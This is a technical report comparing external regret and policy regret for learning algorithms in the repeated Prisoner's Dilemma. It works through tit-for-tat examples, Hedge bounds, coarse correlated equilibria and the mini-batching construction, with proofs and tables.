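# External Regret and Policy Regret When a Learning Algorithm Plays Against Its Own Copy

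## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two ways to score a learner

External regret and policy regret are two measures of how well a learning algorithm has done over many rounds of the same game. Both subtract what the algorithm earned from what a simple alternative, such as taking the same action every round, would have earned. External regret assumes the opponent would have made the same moves against the alternative, while policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to it. The two measures are equal when the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on what the algorithm does, as with the weather, but they can favour opposite behaviour when the opponent responds, which is usually shown with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

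Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised that game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
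|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| **Defect** | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns a player 0.4 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 0.2 more against a defector. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 0.2, while each would get 0.6 if both cooperated.

Repetition complicates the reasoning because a move in one round can change what the other player does in later rounds. A player who earns 1.0 by defecting in one round may face a defector in the next. If the players take turns exploiting each other, each alternates between 1.0 and 0 and averages 0.5. If both cooperate in every round, each earns 0.6, the highest average they can both get when they earn the same amount.

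The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous action. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. A learner, by contrast, is an algorithm that chooses an action each round and adjusts its choices based on past payoffs, with no built-in rule for reciprocating cooperation.

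### Three opponents that are easy to confuse

A copy is an opponent that runs the same algorithm as the learner with the same settings. Most learning algorithms choose actions at random, with probabilities that change as payoffs come in, so the source of the random numbers matters.

Suppose each player draws its own random numbers. If both start at fifty-fifty, they make different moves in the first round half the time. The one that cooperated and the one that defected then adjust differently, and their histories diverge. The research literature calls a match between an algorithm and its own copy "self play", and the two players in such a match may not make the same moves, or even compatible ones, although they share code. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) describes a simple algorithm that picks the equilibrium it profits from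 most and plays its part in it forever. Two copies can each insist on a different equilibrium, and both then do badly.

If the two players use the same random draws, they make the same first move. The payoff table is symmetric, so they also receive the same payoff, adjust identically and make the same move in every later round. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur. Philosophers have long argued over the one-round version of this case. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many decision theorists consider it rational to defect even against a perfect copy, but argues that cooperation does better against an opponent guaranteed to make the same move. Copies with shared draws raise separate problems, so in this report "copy" alone means an opponent with its own draws.

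Tit-for-tat is a fixed rule that keeps no record of payoffs and always answers cooperation with cooperation one round later. The learner's moves influence a copy, by contrast, only by changing the copy's payoffs, so whether the copy answers cooperation with cooperation depends on the algorithm.

All three opponents are adaptive, meaning that their moves depend on the learner's earlier moves. An opponent whose moves don't depend on the learner's is called oblivious. A memory-bounded opponent reacts only to the learner's last *m* moves, and tit-for-tat is memory-bounded with *m* = 1. Many learning algorithms have no such bound. If a copy adds up payoffs from the first round onward, the learner's opening move permanently affects the total.

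### External regret

James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, published the older measure, external regret, in 1957. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces the underlying idea to Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared the utility of an action with that of the best action in the same circumstances. Hannan extended the comparison from one decision to a sequence of games. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013), a player has no external regret if, in the long run, the player could not have earned more by knowing beforehand how often the opponent would make each move. Hannan called the quantity "modified regret", according to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi's *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010), which partly attributes the paper's lack of close readers at the time to his cryptic style. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s.

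A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let *aₜ* be the learner's action in round *t*, and let *u(a, b)* be the learner's payoff from playing *a* against *b*. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, write the opponent's move as a function *gₜ* of the learner's earlier moves:

*bₜ = gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)*

For tit-for-tat, *g₁* is simply "cooperate", and every later *gₜ* returns *aₜ₋₁*. A copy's *gₜ* is the learning algorithm itself, fed with the payoffs that the learner's moves produced, and it is random because the copy makes random draws. Where there is randomness the payoffs below are averages over it. External regret after *T* rounds is then

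*R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))*

The second sum is what the learner earned. The first is what the best single action would have earned, but *a* replaces the learner's move only in the payoff, while the opponent's function still receives the learner's actual moves. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes this as the opponent reacting to the original moves while the player "somehow manages to secretly play" something else. The paper adds that nobody could bring this about, and that it is unclear why anyone should care about the resulting number.

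There are still reasons to care about external regret. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2024) treats low external regret as a natural test of rationality, since an agent ought to do nearly as well as the best response to its partner's average behaviour. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) says the measure is not always satisfactory against an adaptive opponent but gives several reasons to study it, including that in some settings the learner's actions barely affect how well the best action does. External regret is also practical to measure, because anyone can calculate it from the payoff table and a record of the moves, without knowing how the opponent works.

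### Policy regret

Policy regret changes what goes into the opponent's function:

*P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, gₜ(a, …, a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))*

The learner's earnings are the same as before, and the comparator, the alternative behaviour used as the benchmark, is still one action played in every round. But the opponent now responds to a history in which the learner has always played *a*. If the opponent is oblivious, *gₜ* does not depend on its inputs and the two formulas coincide.

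Arora, Dekel and Tewari gave policy regret its name, but the objection that motivates it is older. De Farias and Megiddo (2003) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to make that objection in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Constant defection is the best reply to any fixed sequence of opposing moves, so a player who minimises ordinary regret learns to defect. The algorithm has no way to connect the opponent's cooperation with its own. De Farias and Megiddo wrote that such a player would be very sorry to hear afterwards that the opponent had been playing tit-for-tat.

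More recent work keeps the idea and broadens what the learner can commit to. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) compares the learner with a fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what the learner has observed. The opponent's behaviour is an explicit function of the learner's last *m* policies, so its response settles once the learner has used the same policy *m* times in a row. In Arora's benchmark, the fixed policy faces this settled response from the start. This makes little difference when *m* is small, because it affects only the first few rounds.

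Policy regret is the more sensible benchmark, but it depends on what the opponent would have done if the learner had played differently. The record of play does not contain that information.

### Low regret, and what a learner observes

Regret is low, or sublinear, if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so that regret per round tends to zero. For example, a regret equal to the square root of *T* is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If regret is 0.4*T*, it is linear, and regret per round stays at 0.4 however long the game lasts.

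"Low regret" can describe a particular run of play or an algorithm. When it describes an algorithm, it normally means that regret is guaranteed to be low against every opponent in some class. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2024) defines consistency this way, requiring external regret per round to stay below a chosen threshold, with high probability, against any partner strategy. An algorithm without this guarantee may still have low regret against a particular opponent, including its own copy.

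What an algorithm can achieve depends partly on its feedback. With full feedback, the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned against the opponent's move. Slivkins gives the example of an investor who buys one stock in the morning and can look up every stock's price in the evening. With payoff-only feedback, or bandit feedback, the learner finds out only what its own action earned.

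The standard learner for full feedback is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. It keeps a weight for each action and picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it shrinks each weight according to how badly that action would have done. Exp3 is the counterpart for payoff-only feedback, and it estimates every action's payoff from the payoff of the action it played.

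In the Prisoner's Dilemma, full feedback adds little for a player who knows the payoff table. The four payoffs are all different, so the player can infer the opponent's move from its own payoff. Seeing only its own payoff does restrict a learner that starts without the table. Even full feedback lacks some of the information that policy regret requires. After a round of mutual cooperation, it shows that defection would have earned 1.0, but not how the opponent would have responded in later rounds.

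### Ten rounds of tit-for-tat

Let two tit-for-tat players meet for ten rounds. Both open with cooperation, each then repeats the other's cooperation, and each ends with 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. To score one of them, compare the two fixed actions under each treatment of the opponent:

| Action held for ten rounds | Opponent's ten moves left as they were | Tit-for-tat reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6.0 | 6.0 |
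| Defect | 10.0 | 2.8 |

The opponent cooperated in all ten rounds, and defecting every time against those same moves would have earned 10.0. External regret is therefore 10.0 − 6.0 = 4.0. But a player who had actually defected throughout would have earned 1.0 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the nine rounds of retaliation, for a total of 2.8. When the opponent's reaction is included, the best single action is cooperation, which earns 6.0, so policy regret is zero.

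Both results extend beyond the ten-round game. Liu and colleagues note that external regret over *T* rounds is 0.4*T*, which is linear and therefore as bad as regret can get, up to a constant. Constant defection earns 0.2*T* + 0.8 against tit-for-tat, and its total is lower than cooperation's from the third round on.

Suppose the game is run again with a player who defects all ten times against tit-for-tat. This player earns 2.8. The opponent cooperates once and defects nine times, and no fixed action earns more than 2.8 against those moves, so external regret is zero. Policy regret is 6.0 − 2.8 = 3.2. External regret, the older measure, therefore ranks this player above the previous one, who earned more than twice as much. Arora, Dekel and Tewari warned that an algorithm can lower its external regret by earning more, or it can "cheat" by provoking responses that make the alternatives look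 bad. Here the defections lowered the benchmark from 10.0 to 2.8.

Policy regret also has awkward features. If the opponent in the first game had been an unconditional cooperator instead of tit-for-tat, the record would still show ten rounds of mutual cooperation, but constant defection would actually have earned 10.0, and policy regret would be 4.0 instead of zero. The player cannot tell from those ten rounds which opponent it has met. Nor does a score of zero mean that no better play existed. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last would have earned 6.4, because no eleventh round remained for retaliation. Policy regret does not consider that plan because it compares the player only with strategies that repeat a single action. Liu and colleagues, whose measure also allows strategies that change actions, find that the gain stays at 0.4 however long the game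 lasts.

A player facing tit-for-tat knows in advance how the opponent will react. Between two copies, each player's reaction comes from a learning process that is itself responding to the other, and it is far from obvious that cooperation would be returned. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), reviewing earlier work on play against a copy, notes that the outcome depends on the learning scheme: regret minimisation learns to defect, while some other schemes converge to cooperation with an exact copy. A short proof shows that defection is forced in the case of external regret. Policy regret takes the opponent's reaction into account, but that alone does not make two learners cooperate. Which of the two scores leads two copies to cooperate, and under what conditions?

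## Proof that low external regret leads two copies to defect

Two copies of a learning algorithm cannot keep cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma if their external regret stays low. A player's external regret in this game is a weighted count of the rounds in which that player cooperated, so a player with low regret has rarely cooperated. The proof works for any learning algorithm.

### Counting the rounds of cooperation

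Compare a player's earnings with what "always defect" would have earned against the same opposing moves. In rounds where the player defected, there is no difference. In rounds where the player cooperated, the shortfall is 0.4 if the opponent cooperated too and 0.2 if it defected. Let *x* be the number of rounds of mutual cooperation and *y* the number in which the player cooperated alone. Because defection is dominant, "always defect" is the best fixed action, and the total shortfall is the external regret itself:

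*R(T) = 0.4x + 0.2y*

Each cooperative round adds at least 0.2 to the external regret *R(T)*, so the number of cooperative rounds, *x + y*, is at most *R(T)*/0.2. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, so does the number of cooperative rounds, and the share of rounds in which the player cooperates tends to zero. Conversely, each cooperative round adds at most 0.4, so if that share tends to zero, regret grows more slowly than *T*.

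The calculation depends on the opponent's moves, not on the algorithm that chose them. Cooperating earns at least 0.2 less than defecting against either move, even if the opponent cooperated because the learner had cooperated earlier. The limit on how often the learner cooperates is therefore the same against a copy, tit-for-tat or a person. A copy matters only because it has the same regret guarantee, so the limit applies to both players. If each cooperates at most *N* times, at least *T* − 2*N* rounds are mutual defection.

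Two tit-for-tat players have external regret of 0.4*T*, the highest value the formula allows, with *x = T* and *y* = 0. Against tit-for-tat, a learner with low external regret must nearly always defect in the long run. Tit-for-tat then nearly always defects in reply, so the learner gets about 0.2 per round instead of 0.6.

### How much cooperation Hedge's bound allows

To quantify the limit, we need an algorithm with a known regret bound. Let *U(a)* be the total that action *a* would have earned against the opponent's moves so far. Hedge chooses *a* with probability proportional to exp(*ηU(a)*), where the learning rate *η* sets how strongly past payoffs affect the choice. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof of Hedge's standard regret bound. It uses losses between 0 and 1, which here are 1 minus the payoff. Replacing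 payoffs with these losses doesn't change Hedge's probabilities.

The proof replaces Hedge's expected loss in each round with a quantity called the mix loss:

*−(1/η) ln Σₐ p(a) exp(−η · loss(a))*

The sum inside the logarithm is the factor by which the total weight on all actions shrinks in that round. Adding up the mix losses therefore multiplies these factors together, and only the final total weight remains. That total is at least the weight of the best action, which started with a 1/*K* share among *K* actions. It follows that the mix losses add up to at most (ln *K*)/*η* more than the best action's loss. An inequality due to Hoeffding shows that Hedge's expected loss exceeds the mix loss by at most *η*/8 per round. Putting the two parts together gives

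*R(T) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8*

Lowering the learning rate *η* increases the first term and decreases the second. The terms are equal at *η* = √(8 ln *K*/*T*), where the bound is √((*T* ln *K*)/2).

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.0235 and the regret bound is about 59. Dividing the bound by 0.2 gives at most about 294 cooperations on average, or just under 3% of rounds. The bound holds for every sequence of losses, including one produced by an opponent that reacts to the learner. When two copies play each other, an average of at least about 9,411 rounds must therefore be mutual defection.

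The permitted share of cooperation shrinks as the match gets longer. If Hedge's learning rate is set for 100 rounds, the same calculation allows 29 cooperations, or 29%. For a million rounds it allows about 2,944, or 0.3%. Learners with payoff-only feedback have weaker guarantees. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives the order of their regret as √(*TK* ln *K*), compared with √(*T* ln *K*) for full feedback. Both grow more slowly than *T*, so the share of cooperation still tends to zero.

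### Two Hedge copies from even odds

Each copy's log-odds of defecting, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of defecting to its probability of cooperating, equal *η*(*U*(defect) − *U*(cooperate)). They start at zero and rise after every round, by 0.4*η* (about 0.0094) if the other player cooperated and by 0.2*η* (about 0.0047) if it defected.

A 1% chance of cooperating corresponds to log-odds of defecting of ln 99, or about 4.6. Hedge reaches this level in 976 rounds at the slower pace and in 488 at the faster pace, which requires an opponent that always cooperates. The opponent's cooperation therefore makes the learner defect sooner.

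For two copies, the average rise per round is 0.2*η*(1 + *p*), where *p* is the current probability that the other copy cooperates. If we ignore chance differences between the copies, *p* after *t* rounds is close to 1/√(1 + 3*e*^(0.4*ηt*)). The table compares this path with the slowest and fastest cases.

| Rounds played | Chance of cooperating if the opponent always defects | Two copies | If the opponent always cooperates |
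|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| 250 | 24% | 18% | 9% |
| 500 | 9% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

On this path each copy cooperates about 117 times in the whole match, well below the limit of 294, and the two cooperate in the same round about 30 times. The general bound is looser because it must cover every sequence of losses, including ones in which the better action keeps changing.

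*Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2016) proves a more general result about Hedge. In a strict equilibrium, each player's action is the only best reply to the other's. Once Hedge players are near one, their distance from it shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the learning rate times the smallest payoff gap at the equilibrium. In our table that gap is 0.2, which matches the slower pace above. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the paper's example of a game where this happens from any starting point. If players see only noisy payoffs for the moves they make, the theorem requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. A constant learning rate is enough here because the log-odds can only rise.

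### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Game theorists usually state the result in terms of coarse correlated equilibrium. The definition involves a mediator who draws a pair of moves from a known distribution and tells each player which move to make. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would earn more on average by committing to one fixed action before hearing the mediator's instruction, while the other player keeps following instructions.

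Two learners have no mediator, but their history of play can serve as one. Suppose a mediator draws one of the *T* past rounds at random and recommends the two moves played in it. The most a player could gain by switching to a fixed action is then exactly that player's external regret divided by *T*. Abbadi and colleagues state that if every player's regret is at most *ε(T)*, past play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within *ε(T)*/*T*. When regret is low, this error vanishes as *T* grows, and the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The record can contain correlation even though the players draw their moves independently in each round. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, explain that an average of independent distributions need not be independent. For example, if both players favour one action early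 on and another later, their moves will match more often over the whole record than independent moves would.

In many games the set of such equilibria is large. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, write *q*(C, D) for the probability that the row player cooperates while the column player defects, and likewise for the other cells. The row player must not gain from always defecting, so

*0.4 q(C, C) + 0.2 q(C, D) ≤ 0*

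Probabilities cannot be negative, so both must be zero. The same condition for the column player removes *q*(D, C). All the probability is then on mutual defection, which Liu and colleagues also identify as the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium. If the condition holds only to within an error *ε*, each player can cooperate in at most a 5*ε* share of rounds, which is the counting bound again. (Policy regret has its own counterpart, the policy equilibrium, and Arora and colleagues prove that this is a strictly larger set.)

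Much recent research studies how quickly learners reach these equilibria when all of them use the same algorithm. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret of order √*T* is unavoidable. But an opponent that is also learning changes its behaviour gradually, and an algorithm can exploit this by predicting the next round's payoffs from the last. Between 2015 and 2022 this idea reduced regret in such matches from order *T*^(1/4) to order log *T*, and in 2026 several groups removed the dependence on *T* altogether. The algorithm of Soleymani and Piliouras guarantees each of *n* players, with at most *d* actions each, regret of no more than 96√*n*(2 + log *d*), however long the game lasts. For two players with two actions each, that is about 366, which allows at most about 1,828 cooperations in total. This limit is weaker than Hedge's over 10,000 rounds but stronger from roughly 386,000 rounds onwards.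 The guarantee also assumes that each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action against the other's current probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these improvements only lower the limit on how often the players can cooperate.

### Internal and swap regret

External regret asks only whether one action would have been better throughout. Two more demanding measures let the comparison depend on what the player did. Swap regret assigns a substitute to each action and replaces the action with its substitute in every round where the player chose it, while the opponent's moves stay as they were:

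*max over F of Σₜ [u(F(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]*

Here *F* is any rule that maps actions to actions. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) defines internal regret by allowing *F* to change only one action. Swap regret can be larger than internal regret by up to a factor of the number of actions, according to *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024).

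Players with low swap regret or low internal regret approach a smaller set, the correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a player hears the mediator's recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, and still has no reason to deviate. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) describes external regret and coarse correlated equilibrium as too weak for many applications, so one might hope that a more demanding measure would pick out better outcomes.

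In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stronger measures, internal and swap regret, are equal to external regret. Replacing every cooperation with defection gains 0.4*x* + 0.2*y*, and replacing any defection with cooperation lowers the payoff. The best substitution therefore changes cooperation to defection and leaves defection alone, which amounts to always defecting. The correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are also the same, because every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium and this game has only one of those. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) reports simulations consistent with this, in which both kinds of learner settled on defection within 100 rounds. All three measures hold the opponent's moves fixed, so they leave out any cooperation that the player's own cooperation would have brought about.

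### Limits of the result

The counting proof limits how often a player cooperates in the long run, but does not imply that cooperation ever stops. A player who cooperates only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops cooperating, yet has low external regret, at most 40 after 10,000 rounds. In short matches, the proof may not limit cooperation at all. For eight rounds or fewer, Hedge's regret bound allows cooperation in every round.

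Two Hedge copies with a constant learning rate eventually stop cooperating for good, because their chance of cooperating shrinks exponentially. This follows from a result by D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024) in *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, where such players react to each other's actual moves, as the copies above do. They prove that if the players' probabilities converge to a strict equilibrium, the players eventually make the equilibrium moves in every round.

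The proof also requires defection to be strictly better than cooperation against both moves. If defecting against a cooperator had a payoff of 0.6 instead of 1.0, defection would be only weakly dominant (never worse than cooperation and sometimes better). A round of mutual cooperation would then add nothing to regret, and two players could cooperate forever with zero external regret. A similar difference appears in the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies spread according to their payoffs. According to *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, strictly dominated strategies die out in the deterministic version, while weakly dominated ones may persist.

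In larger games, players can have no external regret even if they choose strictly dominated actions in every round. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, start from a game in which two players want to match each other's choice of A or B. They add a slightly worse version of each action, A⁻ and B⁻, which always pays a small amount *ε* less than the original and is therefore strictly dominated. Suppose the players earn 1 for matching and spend half their rounds on A⁻ together and half on B⁻ together. Each averages 1 − *ε*. A player who had always chosen A, or always B, would have matched only half the time and earned 1/2, so neither player has external regret if *ε* is at most 1/2. The counting proof works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a single action, defection, is the best reply to whatever the other player does.

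How much this matters in practice depends on the algorithm. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that specially chosen algorithms can have low external regret while every player uses strictly dominated actions in every round. But Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of ordinary algorithms abandons such actions. In these games, an algorithm with low swap regret can't keep playing A⁻ in every round, because replacing A⁻ with A would have gained *ε* each time. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes that correlated equilibria exclude dominated strategies, while coarse correlated equilibria may include them.

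When no action is dominant, low external regret may not determine the outcome. In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare, which either can catch alone. Liu and colleagues give each player 1.0 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. When both choose the same action, neither gains by switching alone, so both matching outcomes are coarse correlated equilibria. Any mixture of the two is also one, so two learners with no external regret could average anything from 0.5 to 1.0. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proves that the set of coarse correlated equilibria is the smallest closed set that low-regret play is certain to approach, so the low-regret guarantee alone cannot narrow this range.

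The outcome then depends heavily on the starting point and luck. If two Hedge copies begin Stag Hunt at even odds, hare has an average payoff of 0.65 and stag 0.55, so they tend towards both hunting hare, which gives them less than both hunting stag. If both began with more than a two-thirds chance of hunting stag, stag would have the higher average payoff and they would tend towards it. Similarly, D'Andrea and colleagues show that in games with a payoff only when the players match, Hedge players almost surely settle on one of the matching outcomes, but the theorem does not determine which.

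## Proofs about policy regret against an opponent with a short memory

A learner can guarantee low policy regret if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last few moves. The standard method is to repeat each action for a block of rounds, so that the payoffs reflect the opponent's reaction. Exp3 learns to defect against tit-for-tat when it adjusts after every round, but to cooperate when it adjusts once per block.

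### Origins of policy regret

Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002) studied policy regret ten years before it had that name. Their paper, *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, considers decisions that have long-term effects or carry a penalty when changed, and it lets the loss in each round depend on recent actions as well as the current one. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013), the regret in the 2002 paper is the same quantity as policy regret. The 2002 algorithm needs full feedback and keeps this regret to order *T*^(2/3).

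De Farias and Megiddo published their objection to regret minimisation a year later, using tit-for-tat as the example, and developed the work in a 2006 journal article. They proved theorems about long-run average payoffs but did not define a new kind of regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari found these theorems difficult to compare with regret bounds.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced the term "policy regret" in 2012 and used an extreme case to illustrate the problem with external regret. Suppose that whenever the player takes a certain action, the opponent makes every action lose the maximum amount in the next round. A player who repeats that action forever loses the maximum amount in every round after the first. But external regret stops growing after the first round, because any other action would have lost just as much against the same responses.

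### The two measures conflict against tit-for-tat

The table extends the ten-round example against tit-for-tat to *T* rounds, where *T* is even, and adds a player who alternates:

| Player's behaviour | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.2*T* + 0.8 | 0 | 0.4*T* − 0.8 |
| Always cooperate | 0.6*T* | 0.4*T* | 0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 0.5*T* | 0.1*T* | 0.1*T* |

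No cleverer way of playing makes both kinds of regret low. Suppose the player cooperates *N* times. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then once after each of the player's cooperations, so at most *N* + 1 times. Against those same moves, constant defection would have earned 0.2 per round plus 0.8 for each time tit-for-tat cooperated. The player earned that total minus the external regret *R(T)*, so the player's earnings are at most

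*0.2T + 0.8(N + 1) − R(T)*

By the counting proof, *N* is at most 5*R(T)*, so the earnings are at most 0.2*T* + 0.8 + 3*R(T)*. Constant cooperation would have earned 0.6*T*. Policy regret is therefore

*P(T) ≥ 0.4T − 0.8 − 3R(T)*

If external regret grows more slowly than *T*, policy regret grows like 0.4*T*. The inequality also means that the larger of the two regrets is at least 0.1*T* − 0.2. For the player who alternates, the larger regret is within 0.2 of this bound.

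Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether unmodified Exp3 has low policy regret against opponents with a short memory. The inequality shows that it does not. Exp3 has low external regret even against adaptive opponents, so its policy regret against tit-for-tat must be linear.

### The incompatibility theorem

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved a more general version in 2018. They dispensed with the second player and let the payoff depend directly on the player's own recent moves. In the simplest case there are two actions, A and B, and three possible payoffs:

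| Player's last two moves | Payoff for A now | Payoff for B now |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 1/2 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Playing B after two A's earns an extra 1/2, but the learner then earns nothing in the next two rounds. Apart from the first two rounds, always playing A earns 1/2 per round and always playing B earns nothing. The benchmark for policy regret is therefore about *T*/2.

Each time the player takes B, it gains at most 1/2 and then loses 1/2 in each of the next two rounds. Taking B again during those rounds earns nothing and extends the period without earnings. Each B therefore lowers the player's total earnings by at least 1/2, so a player with low policy regret takes B in only a vanishing share of rounds. In nearly every round, the last two moves were both A, and B would have earned 1 where the player earned 1/2, so external regret is about *T*/2.

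A player with low external regret must almost always play B when the last two moves were both A, because B then has the higher payoff. Each time it does, the payoff is 0 for the next two rounds, so the player earns 1 in at most one round out of three. Its average payoff is at most about 1/3, compared with 1/2 for always playing A, so its policy regret is at least about *T*/6.

A player who repeats A, A, B forever earns almost exactly *T*/3 and has no external regret, so *T*/6 is the right figure. The published proof's conclusion that a player with low external regret earns next to nothing is therefore too strong, but the theorem still holds once this is corrected. The paper's main text has a second error. It describes a symmetric version where breaking a run of two B's also pays 1, and the theorem fails for that version because repeating A, A, B, B earns 1/2 per round and leaves no external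 or policy regret. The paper's appendix uses the asymmetric payoffs above and extends them to longer memories by requiring a longer run of A's.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues suggest that this conflict may not arise in practice, when the opponent is pursuing its own interests and not trying to inflict regret. They support this with a theorem about opponents that are learners of a certain kind. Tit-for-tat is not a learner, but it is a sensible way to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and produces the same conflict.

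### How mini-batching works

Mini-batching, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced for this purpose, turns a learner with low external regret into one with low policy regret. It works as follows:

1. Divide the game into blocks of *τ* rounds, where *τ* is larger than the opponent's memory *m*.
2. At the start of each block, let the original learner choose an action.
3. Play that action in every round of the block, without giving the learner any feedback.
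4. At the end of the block, give the learner the average payoff as if it came from a single round.

The learner now plays *T*/*τ* long rounds, each a block of *τ* ordinary rounds. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the opponent's memory contains only the current action, so the opponent behaves as though the learner had always played it.

We assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed action *a*, we want to bound how far the player's earnings fall short of what the player would have earned by always playing *a*.

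Suppose first that in each block we replace the player's action with *a* but leave the earlier blocks unchanged. This is the external-regret comparison, with blocks in place of rounds. If the original learner's external regret over *J* rounds is at most *R(J)*, the player's block averages sum to at most *R*(*T*/*τ*) less than *a* would give in this comparison. Each block has *τ* rounds, so the player's total earnings fall short by at most *τR*(*T*/*τ*).

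Next, replace the earlier blocks too, so that the opponent has only ever seen *a*. This makes no difference after the first *m* rounds of a block, because the opponent remembers only *a* in either case. In the first *m* rounds the payoffs may differ by up to 1 each, which adds at most *m* per block, or *mT*/*τ* altogether. Finally, if *τ* doesn't divide *T*, fewer than *τ* rounds are left over at the end, and they add at most *τ*. The result is

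*P(T) ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ*

So the proof still relies on external regret. The hypothetical comparison in external regret becomes nearly accurate because the player holds each action for a whole block, which gives the opponent time to react to it.

Longer blocks give the learner fewer chances to learn, but with shorter blocks, a larger share of its feedback reflects the opponent's reaction to the previous block. For a learner such as Exp3, *R(J)* is a constant times √*J*, so the first term grows like √(*τT*) while the second shrinks like *T*/*τ*. Both are of order *T*^(2/3) when *τ* is of order *T*^(1/3). More generally, external regret of order *T*^*q* becomes policy regret of order *T*^(1/(2−*q*)). The same construction works for swap regret and internal regret.

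The player doesn't need to know *m*, because blocks of length *T*^(1/3) become longer than any fixed memory as *T* grows. A player who does know *m* can leave the first *m* rounds of each block out of the average. The original learner then effectively faces an oblivious opponent, so it needs only the weaker guarantee for that case.

The proof requires a fixed limit on the opponent's memory. Many copies of learning algorithms have no such limit, and no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory.

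### Mini-batching against tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat reacts to the previous block only in the first round of the new one. If the player defects after a cooperative block, it earns 1.0 once and 0.2 from then on, for an average of 0.2 + 0.8/*τ*. If it cooperates after a defecting block, it earns 0 once and then 0.6, for an average of 0.6 − 0.6/*τ*. These are the averages for several block lengths:

| Block length | Cooperate after cooperating | Defect after cooperating | Cooperate after defecting | Defect after defecting |
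|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.208 | 0.594 | 0.200 |

With blocks of one round, this is the ordinary game and defection is always better. With blocks of two rounds, defection ties with cooperation after a cooperative block and loses after a defecting one. From three rounds on, cooperation has the higher average payoff whatever the player did before, so the learner prefers it without any change to its rule for choosing actions.

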